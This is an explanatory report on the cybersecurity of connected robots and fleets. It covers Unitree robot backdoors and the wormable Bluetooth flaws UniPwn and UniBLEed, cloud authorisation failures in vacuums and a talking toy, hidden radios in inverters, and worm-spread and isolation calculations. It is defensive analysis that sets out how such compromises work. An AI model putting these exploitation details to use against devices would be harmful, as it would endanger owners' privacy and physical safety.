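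The robot had the means to send more. It captured sound continuously, published camera and lidar data on its internal network, and had a software library for streaming video to the cloud. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge in the shorter paper that their limited inspection couldn't confirm that audio, video or spatial data left the robot. Some later accounts omit this caveat. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, states in a caption that researchers found the G1 transmitting audio and video, although its main text qualifies this with "potentially."

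The amount of traffic gives a partial check, even without reading the messages. The audit counted 187,378 bytes sent to the main server in ten minutes, which is an average of

187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

The ten minutes of traffic contain far too little data for continuous video. They would hold about 23 seconds of telephone-quality speech at the usual 64,000 bits per second, or about four minutes of heavily compressed speech.

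Both papers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for this connection, about 400 times the average. At that rate, the robot would have sent 77 MB. The longer paper calls the figure a delivery rate, so it may be how fast the connection could carry a message rather than how much the robot sent. Readers who take it as an average could conclude that the robot was streaming video.

The byte count doesn't show that the robot sends only routine data. Three status reports come to about 14 kB, less than a tenth of the traffic to that server. Connection overhead and other routine messages may account for the rest. A ten-minute capture is also weak evidence of what the robot does during a long conversation, after a fall or after an update.

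People nearby may be a more immediate problem than the maker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the robot doesn't encrypt the audio, camera and lidar streams on its local network. Another machine on the same part of the network, such as a compromised laptop in the laboratory, could capture them even if the laboratory blocked traffic to Unitree.

### The Go1's remote-access service

Unitree's older robot dog, the Go1, had a more direct way in. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from a hackers' group that registers security flaws, describes an undocumented remote-access service that started with the robot. Anyone with a valid key could take complete control of the dog and use it to enter the network it was connected to. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* adds that the service gave access to the cameras and became active when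 the dog detected an internet connection.

The researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre told Unitree of their suspicions in December 2023 and published the details on 21 March 2025. Two days later, Unitree revoked the key. AHA! still advised owners to disable the service on the robot, because Unitree could issue another key at any time. In the inventory's terms, the service was still powered but unreachable after the key was revoked, and it becomes merely present once an owner disables it.

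AHA! calls the service a backdoor, but companies ordinarily use remote-access products of this kind to maintain equipment behind a firewall. The blast radius is the same whatever Unitree's motive was, because anyone who held the key while it worked could make the robot dog walk and look through its cameras.

A later report, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026), relays Benn Jordan's claim that a Unitree dog sent highly suspicious traffic to Chinese servers when its software determined that nobody was watching. If the claim is true, a simple traffic recording would miss this traffic, because the robot would not send it during the test. But Posch gives no measurements or description of the traffic, so the laboratory can treat the claim only as a reason to record traffic covertly and for longer.

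### Three consumer robots

In *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues detailed the tests on a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner that IOActive also described. The researchers' actions on each machine were less alarming than the attacks they say are possible, though in some cases only slightly.

The Hookii Neomow lawnmower had an open debug service on its local network that gave root access (full control of the operating system) without a password. On the mower, the researchers found login details that every Hookii mower shares. These led them to the maker's message server, where poor protection let them list 267 connected mowers and confirm that they could send commands to any of them. They don't report moving anyone else's mower, so it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that a stranger's mower would have driven off or started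 its blades.

The mower also has its own 4G modem, which bypasses the owner's Wi-Fi and firewall. Hookii documents no way to turn it off, so an owner who disconnected the mower from the home network might wrongly believe it was offline. The mower reported its location every 30 seconds and stored 456 MB of three-dimensional maps of the property. An inventory limited to blades and wheels would miss all of this.

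The researchers found that an outside computer had stayed connected to Hookii's server for 49 days and downloaded 725 MB. It could have belonged to an employee, a contractor or an intruder, but the study doesn't identify the owner.

The Hypershell X exoskeleton attaches to a person's legs, so the damage its motors could do depends on the wearer's strength and footing. The researchers took apart the phone app's code and identified 177 commands, some of which control the motors. They report that the exoskeleton accepts all of them from anyone who connects over Bluetooth, but they describe no test on a person wearing it. They also found a numerical error that could reverse a motor's effort, but they only read about it in the code and didn't trigger it.

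On the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner, the researchers ran 16 commands without authentication, including motor control, movement, water spray and a factory reset. They infer that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot is on a window, but they don't report making a robot fall. Window-cleaning robots usually come with a safety rope, which would limit the fall if the owner had attached it properly. The attack range of about 70 m comes from the radio module's data sheet, not from a measurement through walls and glass.

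The study also lists an unlocked debug port on the window cleaner's main chip, but the researchers didn't test the port. They assumed it was unlocked because the chip's maker ships it that way. An inventory should list the port as "present, state unknown" until someone tests it.

Two of these three inventories would be incomplete without the owner's phone. The window cleaner has no internet connection of its own and uses the phone app to connect to its cloud service, so an attacker who compromises the phone can reach the robot from anywhere. The researchers also got a full list of the robot's commands from the app's code.

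### Radios in inverters, cranes and buses

Similar parts have reportedly turned up in solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. In May 2025, TechCentral carried a Reuters story in which two unnamed people said that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of the two said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios. Utilities usually put a firewall between an inverter and its maker, and a separate radio would bypass it, as the Hookii modem does.

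The sources didn't name the makers or say how many devices they had found, and Reuters couldn't establish how many products the experts had opened. Reuters also didn't report whether the radios had power or had ever connected to anything. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo." The Department of Energy said that the extra functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know about them. It was working on software bills of materials. These are useful but would not normally reveal an extra radio, which takes a hardware bill of materials or opening the device to find.

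US agencies then issued warnings that added little new evidence. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) reports that a Federal Highway Administration advisory of 20 August 2025 described undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems. Highways use such products to power signs, cameras and weather stations, but the article doesn't mention any radio being found in a highway installation. The Department of Transportation said the advisory summarised public and unclassified reporting. pv magazine quoted a complaint that the advisory didn't make clear which equipment was suspect.

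The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (January 2026) said that a Department of Energy report corroborated the news reporting. The Department of Energy report dates from November 2024, six months before the Reuters story. It may contain separate evidence of the same radios, but the alert doesn't say what the evidence is. Three official-looking sources can therefore rest on very few finds, and an analyst shouldn't treat them as independent.

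The advice in these documents is sound even if the evidence is thin. The highway advisory tells authorities to list their inverters, scan for unexpected transmissions, and disable or remove undocumented radios. FRA adds that railways should treat inverters and battery systems as networked equipment rather than passive appliances. The same applies to the example machine's charger.

Port cranes are a better-documented case because investigators could compare the equipment with the contracts. The Record reports that a Republican-led congressional study in 2024 found that Chinese-made cranes had cellular modems that US ports had not requested and that didn't appear in the contracts. According to the study, the modems were meant to collect usage data but were also a significant backdoor. A modem can be both, since a link that sends data out may also let commands in. The study doesn't specify exactly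 what the modems were.

Ruter's bus test is the most useful of these cases because Ruter examined known vehicles and published what it found. A new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls its battery and power supply, which Yutong used for updates and diagnostics. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive updates over the air. According to ScandAsia, changing its software requires a physical connection.

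Yutong disputes part of this, saying in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that updates need the operator's approval, cover only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, and don't affect vehicle control. That is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding of access to the power supply, unless Yutong is describing its practice and Ruter is describing what the connection permits, which is what an inventory has to record.

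Associated Press' *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) reports that Movia, a Danish operator, said the findings showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is consistent with remote stopping if "control" means driving, and Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the buses remotely. Stopping a bus gives less control than steering it, but could still be dangerous on a level crossing or in a tunnel. Movia also said Danish authorities had reported no case of anyone deactivating a bus.

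### The ESP32 "backdoor"

A finding can quickly move up the grades without new evidence, as happened with a claim about a radio chip. In March 2025, the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced a backdoor in the ESP32, a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip that the Chinese company Espressif has sold by the hundreds of millions for smart devices. Tarlogic's researchers had found 29 undocumented commands that could read and change the chip's memory and make it imitate another device.

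The commands were real, but an attacker could not send them over Bluetooth. They work through the interface between the chip's radio and the software that runs it, so an attacker would first need control of that software or a physical connection. Tarlogic changed its description from "backdoor" to "hidden feature." Espressif said the commands were for debugging and promised an update that would remove access to them.

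The commands can help an attacker who already has control, for instance by helping malicious software survive a reset, but they don't give anyone a new way in. The Hypershell exoskeleton's main board uses an ESP32, but its actual weakness was simply that it accepted commands from any phone in range.

### Grading the findings

| Finding | Highest grade that the evidence supports | What remains unknown |
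|---|---|---|
| G1 status reports | Used, by the maker | What the rest of the traffic contained |
| G1 audio and video streams | Reachable on the local network | Whether the robot sends them to the maker |
| Go1 remote-access service | Reachable until Unitree revoked the key | Whether anyone misused it |
| Hookii debug service | Reachable | Whether anyone used it outside the tests |
| Hookii 4G modem | Reachable | Which data the mower sends over it |
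| Hypershell motor commands | Reachable | What they would do to a wearer |
| HOBOT motor commands | Reachable | Whether they would cause a fall |
| Radios in inverters and batteries | Present, according to unnamed sources | Makers, numbers, power and purpose |
| Port crane modems | Present | What they could control |
| Yutong mobile connection | Used, by the maker for maintenance | Whether it would stop a bus in practice |
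| Undocumented ESP32 commands | Present | How much they would help an intruder |

The robots score higher than the power equipment mainly because researchers had the robots on a bench and described what they did. A low grade for the inverters means outsiders know little about them and is not evidence that they are safe.

### Whether the list can ever be complete

A robot has a finite number of parts, which is the best reason to think a complete inventory is possible. An engineer with enough time can identify every chip, X-ray the sealed components and trace each antenna. Each method can also find parts that another misses, since a teardown can reveal a radio that never transmits and a radio survey can detect one inside a component that didn't appear to contain a radio.

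The work is also getting cheaper. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues estimate that their AI agent needed about seven hours to test all three consumer robots, compared with 33 hours for experts. These times are approximate and don't come from a controlled comparison. Even so, a university that could not have paid for a week of specialist work may be able to afford a day with an agent.

It is also possible to estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose two teams examine the example machine separately. One finds n₁ items, the other finds n₂, and m items appear on both lists. The estimated total is

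N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams find 20 and 18 items, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24. Together they have found 23, so about one is missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. When a separate human team tested the Hypershell exoskeleton, its results were similar to the AI agent's, which suggests that few obvious flaws remained.

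The calculation assumes that every item is equally easy to find. A deliberately hidden part is hard for both teams to find, so both may miss it even if their lists agree almost perfectly. A long list of ordinary findings is therefore weak evidence about whether a careful maker or supplier has concealed anything.

A stronger reason to doubt that an inventory can be complete is that a list of parts doesn't show everything the parts can do. A photograph or X-ray of a circuit board can show an ESP32 chip but not its undocumented commands. An attacker may also influence a robot through its sensors, without using any radio or port. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that sound can disturb some motion sensors and light can make some cameras give false readings.

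The inventory also goes out of date. An update can start a service that was disabled during the scan, and a repair can install a different version of a board. A robot with hands can also pick up new hardware. If the example machine fetches a student's phone, it is carrying a cellular radio, a microphone and two cameras that a teardown of the robot would not have found.

Buyers of many robots have to decide how many to open. If a fraction p of the machines contains a hidden radio, the chance of missing it after opening n of them is (1 − p)^n. If one machine in 20 has a radio, opening ten leaves a 60% chance of finding nothing. The laboratory has only one robot, so it can examine the machine it will use.

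A laboratory can get close to a complete list of the parts in one machine on one date, and that list is useful even though it can't cover everything the parts can do. The laboratory should then assume that each computer and radio on the list can do anything its hardware allows, whatever the manual says, and look for barriers that work even if the list is wrong.

### Isolation and removal

A firewall that blocks a list of known servers depends on the inventory, and it stops working if Unitree moves its telemetry to a new address. A firewall that allows only a few approved connections works without a list of everything else the robot might try to reach. For the example machine, the laboratory could allow only a connection to one control laptop. Mayoral-Vilches recommends putting the robot on a separate network and cutting it off completely in sensitive places.

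Network isolation works best when a system has only one external connection. Ruter found that the Yutong bus had a single connection to its critical functions and little integration between its systems, which makes the bus easy to isolate. Ruter is also adding a delay so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure, so this approach may not work for long.

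No firewall stops a radio that doesn't use the laboratory's network. A shielded room does, including for radios that nobody has found. In open space, shielding that weakens a signal by A decibels divides its range by

10^(A/20)

Shielding of 60 dB therefore divides the range by 1,000. A Bluetooth attack that could work from 70 m away would have to come from within 7 cm, and a mobile phone mast that could normally be 5 km away would have to be within 5 m. These figures hold only while the door is shut. A gap around a cable can also ruin the shielding, and a hijacked robot that can open the door can walk out.

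Removing the radio is more permanent than disabling it in software, which an intruder can reverse. Removing only the antenna is less effective, because the radio may still work at short range. Removing a radio module can also disable something the laboratory needs, such as the stop command from a student's laptop, so the robot needs a wired stop first.

Isolation also weakens security, because a robot that cannot reach its maker's servers doesn't receive fixes. Anyone who gets into the room or plugs into a port can then exploit its known flaws. The laboratory can check updates and install them by cable, but few laboratories have someone who can tell whether an update is harmful.

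Neither measure limits what the motors can do. A misled robot in a shielded room can still pour coffee over a laptop, and malicious software installed before it arrived can act without further instructions. The robot can also keep what it records. The Hookii mower had more than 8.4 GB of data in its own storage, and a robot that records conversations in a shielded room can send them as soon as someone connects it to Wi-Fi at a demonstration elsewhere. The laboratory should therefore erase or replace the storage before the robot leaves, or never let it join another network.

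## Whether a compromise stays in one machine

The laboratory can isolate its own robot, but it can't change the keys, cloud accounts and software updates that the robot shares with other Unitree machines. If a credential stolen from someone else's robot also works on the laboratory's, an analysis that covers only the laboratory misses one way an attacker could get in. The laboratory's robot may also hold credentials that give access to other people's robots.

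One view is that distance and speed confine the harm. A robot can hurt only the people it can reach, it walks at about 2 m/s, and its Bluetooth signal fades within tens of metres. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone*, about a 2025 flaw in Unitree's robots, adds that real-world spread depends on how owners configure, patch and run their machines.

The other view is that the fleet is the proper unit of analysis. A shared credential works at any distance, and a command sent through a cloud service can reach ten thousand machines almost as quickly as one. Let M(k) be the set of machines that accept a credential k, and let H_i(k, T) be the worst harm that someone misusing k could do with machine i before the stop. The worst harm across the fleet is then roughly

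H_fleet(k, T) = the sum of H_i(k, T) over all i in M(k).

Walls, weak motors and short arms limit the harm each compromised robot can do. They don't affect how many robots a single compromise can reach, which depends on how the maker issues credentials.

### From robot to robot by radio

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre, who had exposed the Go1's remote-access service, published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth service that owners use to connect Unitree robots to Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw gave root access to the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The four models share firmware, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, 2025). Unitree had built fixed encryption keys into the software, so anyone who learned them could use them on other robots.

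The researchers called the flaw wormable, meaning that an infected robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Their published demonstration only restarts a robot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), another public record of the flaw, lists a proof of concept but includes an assessor's judgement that attackers could not automate the attack, which conflicts with the researchers' view. Neither judgement documents robots infecting each other in large numbers.

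Makris said an attacker could secretly stop an infected robot from installing new firmware, including the maker's fix. On the Go2, according to *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), the fixed key also protected the owner's Wi-Fi password during setup. Someone with the key could therefore get from the robot dog to laptops and other machines on the same network.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

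Laflamme's UniBLEed attack, published in August 2026, also began with the Bluetooth setup and gave him root access to the G1 EDU's motion computer. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his list of what an intruder could do from there, including spying through the cameras and microphones, altering the movement software and disabling collision detection.

An attacker could no longer simply read a robot's secret key out of the software. But Modern Robotics & A.I. explains that Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone logged in to a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Giving each robot its own key doesn't keep a compromise in one machine if an attacker can get all the keys from one service.

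Laflamme tested the attack's spread between two robots in one room. Paganini writes that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range. But The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) treats the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and reports that nobody has confirmed that other Unitree robots are vulnerable. The example machine is a G1 EDU, so it is affected if it runs firmware 1.5.2 or earlier.

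Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. He says this stops the attack as he demonstrated it. On 1 September, Unitree also released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack on the robot itself, but Laflamme hasn't checked that fix. The laboratory should install it anyway and then confirm which version the robot is running.

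### Two robots in a laboratory, fifty in a warehouse

Whether a worm of this kind keeps spreading depends on a simple product, calculated for each infected robot up to the moment when someone cleans or isolates it:

average new infections = robots met in range × chance of success

If the result is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak grows until few uninfected robots are left.

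Suppose the laboratory buys a second G1. An infected robot can then infect only one other, but the two may stand side by side all night, which allows many attempts. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 attempts, so the laboratory should assume that both robots will be compromised if one is. The infection spreads no further unless someone takes one of them near other robots, for example at a trade fair.

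In a warehouse, the robots keep meeting new ones. Rhodes and Nekovee (2008), in *The Opportunistic Transmission of Wireless Worms between Mobile Devices*, worked out how often this happens for phones whose owners walk about at random:

meetings per second = (8/π) × R × ρ × v

R is the radio range, ρ is the number of devices per square metre and v is their average speed. In an example with assumed values, fifty robots walk at 1 m/s around a 100 m by 100 m hall, the worm can cross a gap of 5 m, and one meeting in ten leads to an infection. The hall then has 0.005 robots per square metre, and an infected robot meets another about every 16 seconds.

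| Setting | Robots met in range | Chance of success | Average new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots in a laboratory overnight | 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1, then none |
| Warehouse, each infected robot isolated after one minute | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Warehouse, each infected robot isolated after ten minutes | 38 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

With isolation after one minute, an outbreak infects 1.6 robots on average, including the first. With isolation after ten minutes, the share f of the fleet that the worm eventually infects is given by

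f = 1 − e^(−3.8f)

which comes to about 98%, or 49 of the 50 robots. The tipping point is at about 2.6 minutes, and few warehouses could find and isolate an infected robot that quickly. For the city that Rhodes and Nekovee simulated, with 3,000 phones per square kilometre each moving 2 km a day, the same formula gives owners about three hours.

Patching helps even before it is complete. In the ten-minute case, if 37 of the 50 robots are immune, an infected robot infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out.

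The formula probably overstates the danger from robots that are moving. Warehouse robots follow aisles and meet the same few machines repeatedly, and shelves weaken radio signals. Two robots that pass each other are in range for only a few seconds. *Preventing Malware Pandemics in Mobile Devices by Establishing Response-time Bounds* (2016) models a device as infected only after it has received every packet of the malicious program, so a short meeting may not be enough. But fifty robots that charge next to each other overnight stay in range of their neighbors, as the two robots in the laboratory did.

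### Through the maker's cloud

An attacker who uses the maker's cloud can reach other robots without waiting for them to come near each other. Many connected robots stay logged in to a message server, which passes commands to them and sends their data back. Each robot has a token or certificate that proves its identity. The server should also check what that identity is allowed to do, but in several recent cases the server skipped this check.

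The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal discovered one of these failures when he tried to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reports that the credentials for his own vacuum also gave access to the live camera feeds, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. DroneXL (2026) traces this to a message server that did not limit each user to their own devices. According to a post dated 11 February 2026 that Popular Science reproduces, the flaw also allowed control of the vacuums' movements, and DJI had fixed it. Azdoufal had reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

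Shark's vacuums had the same weakness on a much larger scale. A researcher known as tokay0 found that a certificate from one vacuum let an attacker run commands with root access on others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, this exposed live camera feeds, maps of homes and Wi-Fi passwords. Over 24 hours in one Amazon cloud region, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 (44%) of those devices sent the reply associated with the command feature.

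Those 674,000 vacuums were reachable, but tokay0 took control only of machines he had bought. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, fixed it on 20 July 2026 by changing its cloud service, so owners had nothing to install.

Later in 2026, Azdoufal found a similar problem at Energize Lab, which makes the talking toy robot Eiliko. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Verge, reports that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

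Azdoufal also changed the memory of a Verge reporter's own Eiliko, with the reporter's agreement. The robot then claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Some of the toy's safeguards still worked, and it advised against getting into a stranger's car. Limits on force and speed don't protect a child from harm caused by what a robot says. Azdoufal said an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once, but he demonstrated them on only one robot.

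None of these machines is heavy enough to injure many people by running into them, so these cases are much better evidence about privacy than about physical harm. But Hookii's server exposed 267 lawnmowers with blades, and a server that fails to check permissions will pass on a command to a humanoid just as it would to a vacuum.

A robot may also provide a way into the maker's cloud. Mayoral-Vilches found keys and certificates stored on the G1 that might work on other Unitree services. If they did, a break-in at one laboratory could lead to many others without any radio contact between robots.

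### Through a software update

Makers usually sign their updates with a secret key, and their machines install only software with a valid signature. An attacker therefore needs that key as well as control of the update server to send malicious updates.

A hijacked update could do more damage than any other route, but there is the least evidence for it in robots. None of the attacks on Unitree, DJI, Shark or Energize Lab used one. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) lists abuse of the update channel among the main threats to self-driving vehicles.

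A flaw in the receiving device gives an attacker less reach than a stolen signing key. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Amazon Smart Plug OTA Update Process Out-Of-Bounds Write* (2026) describes a smart plug that mishandled incoming updates, which let an attacker on or near its network run code on it. That attacker would have to get close to each network, while someone with the signing key could reach every plug from one place. Amazon has fixed the flaw.

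### The empty cars in Atlanta

Shared software can also make many machines misbehave without an attacker. In May 2026, news reports described empty cars from the robotaxi company Waymo converging on Battleview Drive, a residential street in north-west Atlanta. Residents had first seen the cars about two months earlier and had seen them in groups in the few weeks before the report, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026).

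The event happened, but its size is uncertain. The often repeated figure of 50 cars between 6 and 7 a.m. is one resident's estimate, given to the local station WSB-TV. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports that videos show more than a dozen cars driving in, turning round in the cul-de-sac and leaving. It attributes the behaviour to a routing error.

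The sum for H_fleet can be too low when many machines gather in one place, because it adds up only the harm that each machine could do alone. One empty car turning round in a cul-de-sac harms nobody, but fifty in an hour crowd a small street and could delay an ambulance.

Shared software also makes it much more likely that many robots will fail at once. Suppose each of fifty robots has a 1% chance per day of walking to the wrong place. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more robots do so on the same day is less than one in ten billion. If the fault is in software that they all share, all fifty might go to the wrong place together on about one day in a hundred. The average is half a robot per day in both cases.

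### Counting the machines behind each credential

The inventory already lists who can reach each part of the robot. The laboratory can add every password, key, certificate and account that the robot accepts or holds, and the number of other machines each one works on.

| Credential | Other machines it works on | What it allows | Who can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory Wi-Fi password | Everything on that network | A connection to the robot's local services | The laboratory |
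| Fixed Bluetooth keys from UniPwn | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 robots with the old firmware | Root access | Unitree |
| The robot's own secret key | None, if the cloud keeps each key for its owner | Bluetooth setup and remote connections | Unitree |
| Unitree account | Before July 2026, it could obtain the keys of other owners' G1 EDUs | Access to robots' secret keys | Unitree |
| Certificate for Unitree's cloud | Unknown | Status reports and possibly other services | Unitree |
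| Update signing key | Every robot that accepts updates signed with it | Any change to the software | Unitree |

The credential with the widest reach determines how many robots a compromise can affect in the worst case. Giving each robot a unique Bluetooth password doesn't help much if they all accept the same update key.

The laboratory should first ask the maker for the numbers. An owner of two robots can also check whether a credential from one works on the other, as tokay0 did with his vacuums. If it does, it is safest to assume it works on all such robots. Testing it on strangers' machines would usually be illegal.

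An outside observer's count of affected machines depends on how long they watch and what they count as reachable. For the DJI flaw, Tom's Hardware gives about 6,700 vacuums, Popular Science nearly 7,000 and the February post more than 10,000. In the Shark case, 674,000 is a fair estimate of how many vacuums an attacker could have commanded within a day. The 1.5 million serial numbers are a better estimate for an attacker willing to wait longer, because some of the machines that didn't reply may have been switched off.

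### Dividing a fleet

Giving each device its own key is the most direct way to reduce these numbers. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which has a separate key for each unit, with Unitree robots that have shared credentials across the fleet. A key stolen from one Spot shouldn't give access to another. UniBLEed shows that the service storing the keys needs to be protected as carefully as the keys.

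Narrow cloud permissions limit each certificate to the messages of its own machine. A security tester in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) describes the Shark flaw as a failure of authorisation rather than authentication. The server correctly identified the vacuum but then let it command the others. With a narrower permission, the same stolen certificate would have reached one machine instead of about 674,000. The maker can make this change centrally, so it also protects machines whose owners never install updates.

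Separate cloud regions can contain a compromise, like the bulkheads in AWS's comparison. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that a Shark certificate worked only within its own Amazon cloud region. This limited the damage from one stolen certificate, but the region still held more than a million vacuums. If the same flaw exists in every region, an attacker can buy a vacuum in each and steal its certificate, so separation slows the attacker but doesn't stop them.

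Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release. The maker sends the new software to a small group of machines and watches them for a while before sending it to the rest. If the first group is 100 robots out of 10,000 and the maker notices a serious fault there, the other 9,900 never receive the update. A malicious update is harder to catch, because its author can program it to behave normally until every robot has installed it. Someone who controls the update server may also be able to skip the stages.

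A maker that discovers an attack may want to stop every robot at once. Cutting power to a fleet of legged robots would make any that were walking fall, so the maker needs a controlled stop that doesn't depend on the compromised software.

### What slower patching costs

Staging takes time because rare faults take time to appear. Suppose a new version makes each robot fall about once in 200 days. If 100 robots run it for one day, the chance of seeing at least one fall is 39%. Raising that to 95% takes about 600 robot-days. The 100 robots could run for six days, or 600 robots could run for one day, putting six times as many people at risk.

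If the update closes a security hole, the other 9,900 robots stay exposed during those six days. The delay may also help attackers, who can compare the new software with the old to find the hole. *Modeling, Analysis, and Mitigation of Dynamic Botnet Formation in Wireless IoT Networks* (2019) simulated a wireless network in which nobody patched the devices, and malware eventually infected about 92% of it. In the same model, the expected cost of patching rose faster and faster as the malware's spreading rate increased.

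How quickly to release an update therefore depends on what it is for. New walking software can wait for a long trial, because the old version still works. A fix for a security flaw that lets robots infect each other should go out much faster, ideally as a small change that doesn't alter the motion software. Owners can switch off Bluetooth in the meantime.

Changes to the cloud largely avoid this trade-off, but companies can still be slow to make them. SharkNinja did not need to update the vacuums or test new software in people's homes, yet its fix came on 20 July, 141 days after tokay0's report on 1 March.

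The laboratory has little influence over this. It can give each robot its own network, password and Unitree account, and charge the robots out of Bluetooth range of each other. Mayoral-Vilches also advises owners to disable Bluetooth, but told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

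## Planning for the worst case or for the likely one

A laboratory with one robot and a small safety budget can't remove every weakness, so it has to choose which harms to prevent first. It can rank them by how bad they could be, H(c, T), or by risk, which also accounts for how likely each one is. The two rankings often differ. A student is far more likely to trap a finger in the example robot's knee than to find it blocking the corridor during a fire, but the blocked corridor could kill someone.

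### Attackers don't need coincidences

Accident rates are a good guide to faults, because a fault has no purpose. For a fault to block the corridor during a fire, several unlikely things have to happen together. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance per year of a fire in which people need that corridor. The robot spends 100 of the year's 8,760 hours there, and one time in ten it would break down in the way. If these are independent, the yearly chance is

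0.001 × (100 / 8,760) × 0.1 ≈ 1 in 900,000

An attacker who controls the robot can send it into the corridor once the alarm sounds, so the last two factors become 1. If there is a 1% chance that someone who intends to do this controls the robot when the fire starts, the yearly chance is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is almost nine times the chance of the accident. The 1% is a guess, and counting past breakdowns can't improve it.

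The chance of an attack can also change quickly. Hacking a robot used to take rare skills, but IOActive argued in April 2026 that it no longer did. Several years without attacks are therefore weak evidence about the risk in the year after someone publishes a flaw or an AI agent makes flaws easy to find.

### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE), a four-phase analysis for power grids and other critical infrastructure. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) starts by assuming that the attacker is already inside the system, has every password, understands the equipment and can afford engineers and tools.

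In the first phase, a team lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its essential work and discards any that nobody could cause through a computer. It scores the rest by severity and ignores likelihood. In the guide's example, each of six criteria gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, and the total is

3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × system integrity + 2 × safety + 1 × cost

The guide scores a real accident at a power plant, where a steam turbine lost its lubricating oil after a power cut disabled the control system. Repairs and lost income came to $42 million. The event gets 38 out of a possible 70 points, or 54%.

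These weights suit an electricity company better than a robot laboratory. Suppose the blocked corridor gets 5 for safety, 3 each for system integrity and cost, and 1 for everything else. Its total is 28 points, or 40%, which ranks it below the turbine, although the turbine accident put people at only a low risk. If the laboratory raises the weight for safety to 3 and lowers the first three weights to 1, the corridor scores 60% and the turbine 47%. The guide allows this change because it tells teams to adapt the weights. A ranking by severity therefore depends on judgement too, even though it avoids guessing at probabilities.

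In the second phase, the team collects everything it can about the systems behind the worst events, working backwards from the parts that would have to misbehave. For the laboratory, much of this information is in the inventory. Freeman and colleagues warn that such a collection is also a guide for attackers, so before starting, the team needs a plan to protect it. The laboratory shouldn't store its list of open ports on the robot's network.

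In the third phase, the team works from the attacker's point of view. It writes plausible attack scenarios, including the access, information and timing each one needs, and looks for choke points that many of them share. The motion computer is a choke point on the example machine because almost every attack that makes the robot walk has to go through it.

In the last phase, the team looks for protections, which make the event impossible to cause by computer alone. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a tank that a hacked controller could overfill. A separate float switch that cuts power to the pump prevents this, whatever the controller does. If no protection is practical, the team uses mitigations, which help detect an attack, slow it down or recover from it. Freeman and colleagues suggest waiting until this stage to consider how difficult each attack would be and whether attackers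 have used the technique before.

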